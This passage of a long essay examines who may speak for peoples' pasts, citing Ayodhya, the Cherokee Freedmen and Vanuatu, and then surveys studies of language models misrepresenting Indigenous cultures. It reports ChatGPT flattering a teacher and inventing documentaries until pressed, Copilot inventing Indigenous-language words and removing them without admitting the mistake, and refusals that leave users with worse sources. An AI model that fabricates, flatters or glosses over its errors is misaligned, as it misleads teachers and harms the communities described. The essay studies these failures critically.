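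Even finding a temple would not have proved the whole claim. The mosque's builders might have found it already in ruins, and no excavation can establish where a god was born. Frontline's *The ASI Report* (2003) also points to signs of a strong Buddhist presence in the area, and the first archaeological survey of the town, in the 1860s, was a search for Buddhist sites. If the land belongs to whoever worshipped there first, Buddhists might have a stronger claim than Hindus.

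The Supreme Court of India decided the case in November 2019. Its five judges accepted that a large non-Islamic building had once stood there, and dated it to about the twelfth century. They found no proof that anyone had demolished it to make way for the mosque, and they held that neither archaeology nor faith could settle who owned the land. They relied instead on evidence of who had used the site. Hindus had long worshipped in the outer courtyard, while the Muslim side could not prove that it had sole possession of the inner part before 1857. The judges awarded the whole site to a trust that would build a temple, gave the Muslims five acres elsewhere, and condemned the demolition of 1992 as a serious breach of the law.

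The judges were right to separate the excavation from the question of ownership. But they expected the Muslim side to document exclusive possession of the mosque over three centuries that had left few records, much as the American judges expected the Columbia River tribes to document 9,000 years of history. The ruling also gave the mosque's site to the people who had wanted the mosque gone.

The Hindu side also had trouble agreeing on who should represent it. Indian law treats a deity as a legal person, so Ram was a party to the case, represented by a human "next friend". An order of Hindu ascetics sued separately for the right to manage the shrine, but the court dismissed its suit because it was filed too late.

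### Peoplehood and stewardship

Some critics conclude from disputes like these that no group should control a culture. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that every culture grew out of contact with others, so none is entitled to own what it produces. Samoan tattooing fits his description, because tattooers have borrowed Western and Polynesian designs since at least the 1930s. In Meskell's summary, Appiah values diversity because it gives free people more ways to live, but he thinks nobody should trap people in differences they want to escape. She criticises as elitist his suggestion that humanity's claim to heritage in his native Ghana might override local control.

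The anthropologist Michael Brown is more worried about the effect on art and speech. In a passage Forsyth quotes, he writes that regulating traditional culture is "bound to have a chilling effect on fair use and artistic expression". Forsyth describes how a few elderly weavers in Samoa taught a group of village women to make a type of fine mat, and many now earn a living from it. Oral history traces the mat to a single village in American Samoa. If that village had owned the design, it could have stopped the women from making the mats.

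Carpenter, Katyal and Riley (2009), in *In Defense of Property*, reply that such critics define property too narrowly, as something a single owner can sell and keep everyone else away from. They start from the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin's argument that some possessions are so bound up with a person's identity that the law should give them special protection. The usual example is a wedding ring, which its owner would not exchange for the price of the gold. Carpenter and colleagues extend this argument to peoples, saying that some places, objects and expressions are so important to a people's identity that it might not survive as a people without them.

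Carpenter and colleagues' main example is the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona, which several tribes hold sacred. The US Forest Service approved a plan to make snow there from recycled wastewater. The tribes sued and lost, partly because the judges feared that protecting the tribes' religious interests would in effect make the tribes owners of public land. Carpenter and colleagues think the judges should have considered stewardship, a duty to care for something whether or not one owns it. A tribe could then have a say in how the government treats the mountain without owning it.

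This is a good answer to Brown when the resource is a mountain. It works less well for a song or a mat design, because a steward who stops others from using a design excludes them just as an owner would. The reply to Appiah is stronger. The Samoans have borrowed from their neighbours for centuries and are still a people, so cultural mixing does not by itself defeat a claim.

But the idea of peoplehood doesn't settle who belongs to a people. The Cherokees who voted to exclude the Freedmen thought they were protecting an Indian nation, and the activists at Ayodhya could say that Ram's birthplace was essential to who they were. The idea of stewardship is more useful here because a steward has duties to others and can fail to meet them. If Watas was only the steward of the land dive, the divers could have demanded to see where the money went.

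### What a workable rule would need

A rule that gives communities authority over accounts or heritage would first need a recognised holder of that authority. The community's members must recognise the holder themselves, and they need some way to replace one who abuses the position. State recognition is useful evidence, but it can't be the only test, because states have refused to recognise many communities. Forsyth recommends that no law create communal rights unless it also contains a working procedure for deciding who is entitled to them, which Vanuatu's act lacked.

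The holder would also need to show a history of dispossession, because that history justifies giving a group more authority over its own past than everyone else has. Hindu nationalists would say they have such a history, so the test has to require good evidence that the loss happened and that the group still lacks the power to tell its own story. Hindus in India have their own universities and publishers and most of the votes, so a special right would add to the power of people who already have plenty. The same test applies within a community. The Cherokee Nation has a strong claim against outsiders because the United States dispossessed the Cherokees, but a very weak claim against the Freedmen, whose ancestors the Cherokees enslaved.

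As Hodder argued, descent is a poor substitute for this history. The Freedmen's case gives another reason to distrust it, because a test of descent relies on records, and the record-keepers may have sorted people by skin colour.

Dissenters also need protection. A holder might approve a museum label, but a member who thinks the label is wrong should be free to say so publicly, and outsiders should be free to report the disagreement. This freedom conflicts with the right to withhold. If one member of the family with the secret song publishes it, the others can't make it secret again. It seems reasonable to let members dispute anything their leaders say about the past but forbid them to disclose what they promised to keep secret. Dispute and disclosure will sometimes be hard to tell apart, because leaders can call an embarrassing fact a secret.

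Finally, someone other than the claimants has to settle overlapping claims. A court may be suitable, though the Cherokee and Ayodhya cases show that the outcome can depend heavily on who can bring a case and who has to prove what. It may also be possible to avoid creating an owner. Forsyth, in *How can traditional knowledge best be regulated*, compares a property right with a "toolbox" of smaller measures. In her earlier article, the measures include research permits, labels of authenticity and the recognition of customary law. She limits her advice on balancing the interests of all users to Pacific states, where Indigenous people are the majority, and says it may not suit countries where they are a minority.

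Vanuatu has managed one compromise of this kind. To promote its tradition of sand drawing, organisers worked with local representatives to choose about 80 drawings that anyone could use at festivals or show to tourists. They left the many secret drawings alone, so they never had to decide who owned them. But sand drawing consists of many separate designs, and Forsyth doubts the same approach would work for a single ritual like the land dive. It would have been no easier to apply at Ayodhya, where both sides wanted the same piece of ground.

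## What do language models get wrong about Indigenous cultures and histories?

The travel agents who sold tickets to the land dive on Pentecost had to decide which local leader to believe, but anyone can get a description of the dive from a chatbot without asking a local leader. Researchers and Indigenous writers have reported that models make false statements, blend distinct peoples together and write as if they were members of a community. Critics also warn that models attribute one people's stories to another and repeat insults or secrets.

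The evidence for false statements and blending is fairly good, but there is much less on misplaced stories and almost none on secrets. Most studies that focus on Indigenous peoples are small, and several used models that developers have since replaced. The large studies are mainly about other groups.

### Invented words and films

Australia's national curriculum requires teachers to cover Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures, and many teachers worry about getting them wrong. *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (Alterator, Maddox and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when these teachers turn to a chatbot, by giving ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot increasingly complex requests that imitated teachers with different levels of knowledge.

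One request was for a Welcome to Country. "Country" means a people's land and waters together with the people who belong to them, and only an elder can give the Welcome. Other people can give an Acknowledgement of Country, which is supposed to be personal. ChatGPT called the request "wonderful" and produced guidance for an Acknowledgement, but kept calling it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference correctly, then added unrequested phrases that were supposedly in an Indigenous language but used words that do not exist. When the researchers objected, Copilot removed the phrases without mentioning that they had been a serious mistake.

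For a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed nonexistent documentaries with titles assembled from parts of real titles. When researchers questioned the list, it gave them detailed advice on how to find the films. They had to question it persistently before it replied that the films did not exist.

These examples don't show how often such mistakes occur, and newer versions may make fewer of them. According to the article, ChatGPT might warn a user that only an elder can give a Welcome, so the same request can evidently get a better answer. But the teachers most likely to ask a chatbot know the least about the subject, and they would have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one.

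Made-up language has also turned up in books. The linguist Antti Arppe (2024), in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, checked sample entries from a series on Amazon that claimed to teach the most common words of Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada. Of eight verbs, five were entirely wrong, two had roughly related meanings, and one was more or less right. Three of seven nouns were also entirely wrong. The series translated "time" as *amisk*, which means "beaver". Its verb for "get" means to have a meal, so a learner trying to say "I get two medicines" would say something closer to "I eat two medicines".

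Arppe first feared that someone had copied his laboratory's own dictionary, but he found no sign of direct copying. He then asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words and got similar gibberish. Its answers also contradicted one another. In a list of verbs, *mīcisow* meant "to eat", which is about right, but in a list of adjectives it meant "good". *Pākwāhk* meant "to run" in one list and "to play" in another. Mistakes from a faulty dictionary would be consistent, so ChatGPT seems to have produced strings that looked like Cree and given them whatever meanings fit the request. This was a small model from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

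Arppe inferred from the resemblance that a chatbot had written the books. There were other signs of fraud. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* reports that the supposed author, a Cree instructor named Thomas Bear, left no trace online and that the book's ISBN matched nothing. APTN left open whether AI was involved. One customer had complained that Cree doesn't really have adjectives, which was awkward for a book of Cree adjectives. (ChatGPT also gave Arppe ten of them when he asked.)

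Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought a similar book about her own language, Anishinaabemowin. In Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, she says the fake author's name and community change to suit each language. A fraudster could have done this without AI, but doing it for so many languages would have been slow.

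Fewer tests cover history. In January 2025 the blog Censored News asked ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek about the boarding schools where the United States and Canada sent Indigenous children to separate them from their cultures. DeepSeek answered that a Canadian school had punished children with an electric chair and that the United States had committed genocide in its schools. ChatGPT's answers denied that the chair was used and did not attribute genocide to the United States. ChatGPT was wrong about the chair, which survivors of St. Anne's school in Ontario have described. Whether the schools amounted to genocide depends partly on a legal definition, so a careful historian might not give a one-word answer.

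Censored News also cites the Washington Post's count of 3,104 deaths at the American schools between 1828 and 1970, about three times the Interior Department's figure. A chatbot that gave the official number would quote a government source correctly but still mislead its user. One blogger's questions to two models are weak evidence about chatbots in late 2026, but formal tests of current models on Indigenous history are hard to find.

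### Many peoples, one picture

Cultural flattening is the reduction of many distinct peoples or traditions to one generic picture. A text can do this without saying anything false. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) examined very short model-generated stories about American students who excelled at various subjects. Forty-seven of the stories mentioned Native Americans, and over 75 per cent of those treated them as historical objects of study instead of people living today. In one, a girl called Amy does well in social studies and writes essays full of empathy for "displaced Native Americans", which is sympathetic but places Native people in the past. Another story has a Native student, Ben, who is good at economics, but it presents his success as a surprise that "defied stereotypes".

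This evidence is limited to forty-seven stories from old models, but the pattern resembles the work of colonial archaeologists who treated living peoples as unchanging relics of the past. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) also found omission and stereotyping in open-ended stories, and stressed that these appeared without users trying to provoke them.

Qadri and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the problem worldwide. They distinguished omission, where a culture doesn't appear at all, from simplification. To measure omission, they asked models for travel recommendations for people interested in culture and counted how often each country came up. According to *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), Qadri and colleagues treated a country as minimally represented if it appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of the recommendations. To measure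 simplification, they had models describe cities and compared how much of each description was about culture with how much was about the economy.

Researchers can use this method to measure erasure, but counting by country would miss most Indigenous peoples. For example, a model could recommend Australia every time without ever mentioning an Aboriginal people.

*TALES* (2025), a large study from India, had six models generate stories about Indian cultures in English and 13 Indian languages. The 108 annotators, from 71 regions, marked passages that misrepresented those cultures. They found such passages across the models, most consistently about food, social practices and social norms. The models did worse on lesser-known regions, and worse in Indian languages than in English. *TALES* then turned the marked passages into direct questions about culture, which the models answered surprisingly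 well.

A model might put the wrong dish in a story's wedding scene and still name the right one when asked. This may be because a direct question specifies which fact is needed, whereas a story needs dozens of small details that nobody has asked about. Whatever the reason, adding more facts to a model may not improve its stories much, and a quiz will overstate how accurate they are.

Models also rely on stereotypes when a request leaves out information. *FairI Tales* (2025) tested them on 85 Indian identity groups, including tribes. In scenarios that hinted at a stereotype without linking it to any group, some models followed the popular stereotype over 70 per cent of the time. Letting the models explain their decisions did not always help.

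Tests of this kind work best for large groups, because annotators have to agree on what the stereotype is. *IndoBias* (2026) points out that in Indonesia, annotators can agree on stereotypes about the Javanese, but small communities in Papua often have no widely known stereotype. The test then leaves those communities out, so it can't show whether a model is biased against them. *IndoBias* therefore has a second track that covers 336 Indonesian groups.

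A language model can write a language well without knowing the culture of the people who speak it. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (October 2026) tests eight models on the culture of the Igbo, one of the largest peoples in Nigeria, and scores their cultural knowledge separately from the quality of their language. Cultural mistakes in fluent text are harder to catch than bad Cree, because a reader who doesn't know the culture has no reason to be suspicious. Models probably know less about peoples with only a few thousand members than about the Igbo, since the models in *TALES* did worse on lesser-known regions.

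### Writing as a First Nations person

McMaster, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation*, examined what chatbots write when users tell them to adopt the persona of an Australian First Nations person. They considered the instruction itself problematic, but anyone can give it. The four researchers used collaborative autoethnography, a method in which people record their own reactions and analyse them together. They found the texts superficial, generalised and culturally insensitive. The texts tended to portray Australia's many First Nations as one people and often drew on Western narratives about them.

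Four people's reactions can show what is wrong with a text, but not how common the fault is. The researchers also knew they were reading machine-written text, which may have made them harsher. In a stronger test, First Nations readers would judge a mix of generated texts and texts by First Nations writers without knowing which were which. The models were probably old, too, because the same team had already presented related work in November 2024, titled *First Nation academics' perspectives on misappropriating generative AI outputs*.

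Some researchers and companies had begun using language models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents when Angelina Wang and colleagues compared the two in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024). Their studies included 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 demographic identities and nine questions. Four models answered as if they held the same identities. The models misportrayed the groups and understated the differences within them.

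Flattening can happen even when every answer is reasonable. Suppose that 100 Aboriginal people say what they would most like children to learn about their culture. Thirty say language, and the other 70 give many different answers, none shared by more than five people. A model that generates the most likely answer will produce "language" nearly every time, and the views of the other 70 people will rarely appear.

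Misportrayal probably has a different cause. Writers seldom state their own ethnicity but often mention other people's, so the phrase "an Aboriginal woman" appears mostly in text about Aboriginal women, much of it by outsiders. A model writing as an Aboriginal woman may therefore portray her as an outsider would. Wang's study wasn't about Indigenous peoples in particular, but this explanation should apply especially well to small peoples that outsiders have long written about.

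A false account also does more harm when it is written in the first person, because readers take it as testimony. If a chatbot writes "my grandmother taught me this", a reader may trust the next sentence more than a museum label. The fake Cree teacher Thomas Bear relied on the same kind of trust.

Chatbots can also lead people to adopt such personas. In tests by Alterator and colleagues, a chatbot produced a lesson plan that had pupils write from the perspective of an Indigenous person during the Second World War and "emphasise empathy". The researchers warned that this could easily produce racist depictions and hurt Indigenous pupils. Teachers set exercises like this long before chatbots existed, so the model may have copied the practice from them.

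### Stories on the wrong Country

In *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World*, the lawyer Terri Janke (2026), a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam woman, explains that a story belongs to a particular Country and that nobody may mix it with another people's Country. AI does not account for these boundaries. Janke calls moving a story to another Country without cultural authority "a cultural transgression", though an outsider might not even recognise it as an error.

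A chatbot could repeat a creation story word for word but attribute it to a people 500 kilometres away. This seems most likely to happen to peoples about whom little has been written, because a request for their stories may bring up those of a better-documented neighbour. ChatGPT's invented documentaries show that a model can combine pieces of unrelated sources into something plausible. But Janke argues from how AI works and gives no recorded case of a misattributed story, and there seems to be no measurement of how often it happens.

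A similar error appeared in AI-generated images that Kenya's State Department of Culture used in a 2024 public campaign about the Maasai. Kasosi (2025), who is Maasai, objected in *Indigenous Peoples and AI* that the images showed men wearing a neck ornament that only women traditionally wear. The rule doesn't cover every neck ornament, since his article also includes a photograph of a Maasai choker that both sexes wear. An ordinary photograph could have shown a man in the women's ornament only if a man had actually put it on.

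Critics in Australia have made similar complaints about AI-generated pictures that show Indigenous people with inaccurate body markings, according to AIhub's *How AI images are flattening Indigenous cultures* (2025). Adobe's stock image site also hosted AI-generated "Aboriginal artwork".

### Insults, names and secrets

Janke also warns that developers may have trained models on old sources full of derogatory language and stereotypes, which the models can then spread. Alterator and colleagues report that both chatbots produced racist stereotypes when asked for a physics lesson with Indigenous perspectives. Their example is ChatGPT's suggestion that pupils compare those perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", which implies that Indigenous knowledge is the opposite of science. That suggestion alone is arguably clumsy rather than racist, since a good lesson could compare the two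 if it treated both as knowledge about how things fly.

Some material is harmful only in certain circumstances. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities have mourning rules about speaking of the dead and using their images and voices. The policy library APO puts a warning about this above its record of *Relational futures*, a report on Indigenous people and AI, so readers can decide whether to continue. A chatbot might name a dead person halfway through an answer about something else, when it is too late to warn the reader.

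There is hardly any evidence on how often models repeat knowledge that a community keeps secret, and it's hard to see how researchers could collect it openly. To test whether a chatbot would reveal the song that belongs with the carved mask, a researcher would need to know the words to recognise them. If she typed some of them into a commercial chatbot, she would disclose them to the company that runs it, and if she published a positive result, she would tell everyone where to find the song. A lack of reported leaks is therefore weak evidence that leaks are rare.

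### Worse than what?

Long before language models existed, settlers got a people's history badly wrong by crediting a lost race with the mounds of eastern North America. To find out whether chatbots are making matters worse, researchers would have to compare chatbots' answers with what people would have read instead, but they rarely do this.

*Indigenous (Mis)Representation in Emerging LLM Research Methodologies*, by Hanson and Kugel, examines 52 supposedly progressive Western films drawn from ChatGPT, Gemini and the top Wikipedia results. Hanson, a history student at the University of California, Riverside, compiled the list and judged how the films cast and portrayed Native people. Hanson and Kugel conclude that using language models for research "only exacerbates the spread of misinformation".

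That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The list mixed the chatbots' suggestions with Wikipedia's, and Hollywood spent decades casting white actors as Native characters, so a list of Westerns from almost any source would have many of the same faults. To show that chatbots make things worse, Hanson would have had to compare the films they suggested with those that Wikipedia or a librarian recommended. Hanson makes a better complaint that the suggestions implied the films fairly represented Indigenous history.

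Chatbots are probably worse than books at giving credit. Alterator and colleagues checked chatbots' answers against two guides that help Australian teachers choose Indigenous materials, and the answers consistently failed to meet even basic attribution requirements or to acknowledge the people who hold the knowledge. La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history* describes this as knowledge disconnected from its authors and custodians. Even a bad book normally has an author whom readers can look up and communities can write to. The fake Cree dictionaries had no such author, but that was also how people could tell something was wrong with them.

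Other researchers have noticed how little evidence there is. *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (2025) searched systematically for peer-reviewed studies of the subject in higher education, found none, and broadened the search to include reports from outside academic journals. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) says that researchers still have no systematic way to measure which cultures models are most likely to distort, or to predict this before a model is released. It adds that better tests would still not explain where in a model's development the distortion enters.

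### What Indigenous users said

For *Relational futures*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about AI. Thirty-six people answered an online survey, and 22 took part in yarning circles, which are group conversations in an Indigenous tradition. Even if the 36 had been picked at random, a percentage from the survey could easily be off by 16 points in either direction. The study is therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than for its numbers, and *Relational futures* calls its findings initial.

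Participants used AI a lot but had mixed confidence in it, according to *Been briefed* (elliottbledsoe.wtf, 2026), a summary of the report. Their worries included bias, the taking of Indigenous knowledge, and false answers that sound certain. One participant quoted in *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) had found that AI sometimes misses the emotional weight of First Nations experiences, and took this as a reminder that "cultural authority must always sit with mob, not technology". "Mob" is an Aboriginal English word for one's own people.

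The researchers also showed participants an AI-generated picture of an older Indigenous man in futuristic equipment and asked whether an "AI Elder" like this could be useful, for example to people reconnecting with their culture. Participants bluntly asked whom the Elder would speak for, whom it would answer to, and how it could have a real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell explain that people trust Elders for their relationships and responsibilities over many years, as well as for what they know.

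Better accuracy would fix the invented words and the mixing of different peoples, but it would not resolve this objection. However, the picture was deliberately provocative, and calling a machine an Elder makes people more likely to reject it. Participants might have responded better to a tool for searching recordings of real Elders that gave each speaker's name and community.

According to the summary by elliottbledsoe.wtf, participants also hoped AI would bring easier access to services, support for reviving languages and culture, and greater community wellbeing. One participant, whose biggest concern was "that we get left behind", wanted Indigenous people to be involved in designing and training AI systems.

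Some projects already offer benefits of this kind, though many use simpler technology than a chatbot. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 53 studies from 2012 to 2023 and describes a prototype app from Curtin University in Western Australia. A user points a phone at a wildflower, and the app identifies it and plays its name in the Noongar language. An app like this only chooses from a list of names, so it may misidentify a flower, but it won't make up a Noongar word the way Copilot made up phrases for the Acknowledgement of Country.

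## Does the argument against outside interpretation apply to language models?

The moderate version of Hodder's position would give every group the means to develop its own account, while leaving all accounts open to debate. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every account of a people's past goes beyond the evidence.
2. What the interpreter adds reflects the interpreter's assumptions and social position.
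3. Accounts affect the people they describe.
4. Outsiders' accounts crowd out those people's own accounts.
5. Outsiders should therefore help peoples to develop their own accounts.

The conclusion also depends on the moral assumption that those who crowd others out owe them some help, which most people would probably grant. It is less obvious that the four premises hold for a language model.

### Going beyond the evidence

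Hodder wrote that interpretation always means "saying more than is actually there". For *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old, write 200 short descriptions of a day in the life of a Neanderthal, and these contained plenty of examples. In one, the family ends the day "sharing stories and songs around a fire", although archaeologists have no direct evidence of Neanderthal songs. In another, the men hunt large game while the women and older children gather plants. An image model added glass vessels and metal tools, which nobody made until tens of thousands of years later.

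Answering the request required some invention, because nobody can describe a whole day without filling gaps. A user who asks only for the date of a skeleton may get just a figure from a published paper. Scholars also add more when a question requires it, but an archaeologist can go back to the bones to check how much she has added. A model works mostly from other people's accounts, which already contain additions, and its answer may not show which parts were found and which were guessed.

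### Whether a model has a position

A language model has no childhood and belongs to no class or race, and in *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) thinks this could give it an advantage over scholars, who have a nationality, an education and an employer. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race or religion, which real people find very hard. Neuman suggests that a model might come closer, because it can represent the arguments of both colonizer and colonized without being either. He calls the possible result a "view from everywhere". If models had such a view, what they add to the evidence would not reflect any particular social position.

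Neuman presents this as a hypothesis, and he concedes that companies select the training text and shape the answers. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) think that such choices, which raters also make, give a model a position. They describe this position as a somewhere that has "forgotten its address". They would rather ask where an answer comes from than whether it is biased, because bias implies a neutral standard, and people rarely agree on one for cultural questions.

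An experiment on disputed inventions partly tests whether language models give a view from everywhere, which should be much the same in every language. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven widely used models, in twelve languages, about 21 inventions and discoveries, and analysed 75,896 answers. When the question about radio was in Russian, 85 per cent of answers named the Russian claimant, Alexander Popov, compared with 48 per cent in the other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared in 98 per cent of answers in Chinese and 79 per cent in the others.

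After adjusting for the length of the answers and other factors, the researchers found that using the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of naming that claimant by about 80 per cent. A name that would otherwise appear in half the answers would appear in about 64 per cent. As a check, they included magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants are all associated with English, and found little or no effect of language there.

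Models therefore have positions, though less fixed ones than a scholar's. They can also reflect the views of a particular period. Magnani and Clindaniel compared their Neanderthal texts with summaries of a century of research, and found them closest to the scholarship of the early 1960s. They suspect that copyright is part of the reason, since old work is easier to obtain. Most of the 378 articles they could download in full dated from 1927 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but paywalls still make recent research harder to collect than old books.

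An insider's model could still be wrong. According to Stanford's Clayman Institute, the philosopher Wendy Salkin warns that arguments from insiders' knowledge may depend on the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity. Such arguments can also leave members with the whole burden of explaining their group to everyone else.

### Effects on the people described

The Anishinaabe author Lenore Keeshig wrote that "stories are power" in *Stop Stealing Native Stories*, where she criticised *Where the Spirit Lives*, a film about Canada's residential schools in the 1930s. The film ends with a Native girl and her brother riding off into an empty wilderness, so viewers could leave thinking the children had escaped.

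An account can do this kind of damage no matter who or what produced it. The story of the vanished mound builders would have been just as useful to settlers who wanted land if it had come from a chatbot. Farida Shaheed, then the United Nations' expert on cultural rights, described people on all her country visits trying to recover their history and have others acknowledge it (*Report of the Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights*, 2013).

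It is much harder to find evidence of how far chatbots' answers change what teachers, judges or officials do. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that models have a "credibility excess", meaning people believe them more than they should. If that is right, a false account from a chatbot may do more harm per reader than the same account in an old book.

### Crowding out other accounts

Guey and colleagues found less crowding out than a critic of chatbots might expect. Only 4.6 per cent of answers gave one name as settled fact, as a schoolbook does when it credits one inventor. Another 60.5 per cent treated the credit as fully open, and the rest named a main claimant while acknowledging rivals or a dispute.

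The omissions were concentrated in disputes between a famous English-speaking claimant and obscure rivals. In the dispute over insulin between the Canadian Frederick Banting and rivals such as the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, 23.6 per cent of answers gave a single name. Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers appeared in nearly every answer about their inventions, whatever the language. When a question named two claimants, the share of single-name answers fell from 11.2 to 3.1 per cent, but users can ask such a question only if they already know about the rival.

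Indigenous peoples probably fare worse. Popov is honored with a national holiday in a large country whose language is widely used online. The study covered no Indigenous languages with few speakers, but Guey and colleagues warn that when a community has little text online, using its language may not bring up its accounts.

Chatbots also crowd people out differently from books. A publisher that has just brought out one book about a people may turn down the next, whereas a user satisfied with a chatbot's answer may never open the community's own website. But a chatbot could also send users to that website who would never have looked for it, so developers have some control over whether this premise is true.

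The argument therefore applies to models, though the evidence for crowding out is mixed. A model cannot owe anyone help, so any duty falls on the companies that build and deploy it.

### Where the case is stronger than for scholars

Most scholars' books reach a small audience, and reviewers can correct them in public. But a developer's decision about sources or tone can affect descriptions of hundreds of peoples at once. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) points out that billions of daily interactions with AI systems can imply that some languages and ways of knowing do not matter.

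Those descriptions also reach the user in a single voice, with much the same tone for a clan's origins as for the boiling point of water. That voice is not always overconfident, since most answers about inventions acknowledged a dispute. The share of single-name answers ranged from 1 or 2 per cent to about 12 per cent, depending on the model. But users had no sign that asking the same question in another language might have brought up different people.

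A model also has no relationship with the people it describes. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, set out a common view of when someone speaks for a group. The group must intend to say something and authorise a particular person to say it, and that person must know of the intention and the authorisation. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom officials treat as spokespersons even though the group has not authorised them.

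One of their examples is Jay, an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia. When colleagues asked him what Aboriginal people wanted, he would reply, "You need to go out and ask Aboriginal people yourself." They still took his opinions as the Indigenous perspective, so he resorted to a "blank face". A chatbot has even less authority than Jay to give "the Aboriginal view", but it may well do so if asked.

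If Jay had misrepresented his community, its members could have confronted him. An archaeologist who offends villagers may have to face them again next season. Murray-Rust and colleagues emphasise that a model's words have no accountable speaker. The company that developed the model can receive complaints, but its staff may never have met the people concerned and may be unable to explain why the model produced a particular sentence.

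Developers also have a weaker claim to academic freedom than scholars do. Academic freedom protects scholars because those who fear punishment won't publish unwelcome findings. A chatbot answering a passing question about a people has usually done no original research on them, and it has no career to lose. If its developer limits the answer, readers can still buy books by historians who did the research.

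But scholars also use these systems. Kansa (2026), in *Archaeology in the AI Era*, warns of archaeology's growing dependence on commercial AI services. If a historian relies on a model to search and summarise a large archive, restricting the model also restricts her.

### Where it is weaker

A human author can step aside when members of a community ask. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. The paper opens with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about the lives of Native women in the first person. In 1988 a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed.

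Readers who wanted books about Native women could then turn to those authors. A chatbot's refusal doesn't direct anyone to a better source. Some users will give up, and others will turn to free sources, which for the mounds of eastern North America include nineteenth-century books about a lost race. According to notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Alcoff rejects a general retreat from speaking about others, partly because it undercuts effective political action. A historian who kept quiet about a massacre to avoid speaking for the victims would help the people who want it forgotten.

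Communities also have less to bargain with when they deal with developers of language models. A tribe can refuse to let an archaeologist dig on its land, and a family can refuse to give a geneticist DNA, so researchers who need access have a reason to listen. A developer whose model has already learned from published books doesn't need this kind of access.

Even if a developer is willing to cooperate, a council has no draft to approve, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time. The council can't easily object afterwards either, because the answer appears on one person's screen and the community may never learn about it.

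### The free-expression objection

According to the publisher's summary of *Listening to Old Woman Speak* (Groening 2004), First Nations writers in Canada had long asked non-Native authors to stop appropriating Native voices, and many of those authors called the request censorship. With chatbots, the censorship objection is more about readers than authors. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". A model has no such freedom, but its users do, including community members who doubt what their elders have taught them.

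Control by a group can also silence its critics. In 2003 Oxford University Press published *Shivaji: Hindu King in Islamic India*, by the American academic James Laine, about a seventeenth-century ruler whom many people in western India revere. According to Complete Review (2004), the publisher withdrew the book from India that November. In December activists from Shiv Sena, a regional party, assaulted Shrikant Bahulkar, a historian whom Laine had thanked in the acknowledgements, and blackened his face. In January attackers struck the institute where Laine had done some of his research.

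The legal dispute lasted until 2026. The Independent (2026) quotes the publisher's apology, which described statements on four pages as "unverified". ThePrint's *Why Oxford University Press apologised for a Shivaji book 20 years later* reports that a court had directed the publisher to apologise. The statements may well have been poorly supported, but a correction would have dealt with that. If a developer let self-appointed defenders of Shivaji decide what its model could generate about him, the men who attacked Bahulkar might be among those deciding.

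The best reply is that giving a people room to speak is different from giving it a veto. The writers who approached Cameron asked her to move over, and she was free to refuse. Native authors have freedom of expression too, but it does them much less good if publishers have already given their attention to outsiders' books.

Shaheed's report supports this reply. She worries about governments that promote one interpretation of the past and ban or marginalise the others. She recommends that schools teach history from several perspectives, so that people have access to their own heritage and that of others. She was writing about states and textbooks, but a chatbot that gives millions of people only one account creates a similar problem. By her standard, a chatbot should include both a people's own account and what geneticists have found.

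This reply justifies giving communities a say in what models generate about them, but not a general right to decide it. Such a right would give their leaders the power that Laine's opponents wanted. A developer can defer to those leaders without breaking any law on free expression, but if the few companies that run the most popular chatbots all did so, many readers would never see the criticism.

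A narrow right to withhold is easier to defend. If models omit the words of a family's secret song, the public loses very little and can still criticise the family. The right would be dangerous if it also covered what the family's leaders did with the museum's money.

### One question, five answers

Suppose a user asks where the imaginary coastal people who made the carved mask came from. Their council writes on its website that they have always lived at the mouth of their river. Geneticists who compared DNA from ancient and living people have good evidence that most of this people's ancestors came from further north about 4,000 years ago. The people's origin story has a secret part, in which the first ancestor grows from a cedar root. Only initiated members may hear it, but a collector printed it in 1911, and his book is now free online.

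A chatbot might give any of these answers:

- Blended summary: "This people has lived at the river mouth since time immemorial, having migrated from the north about 4,000 years ago. Legend has it that the first ancestor grew from a cedar root."
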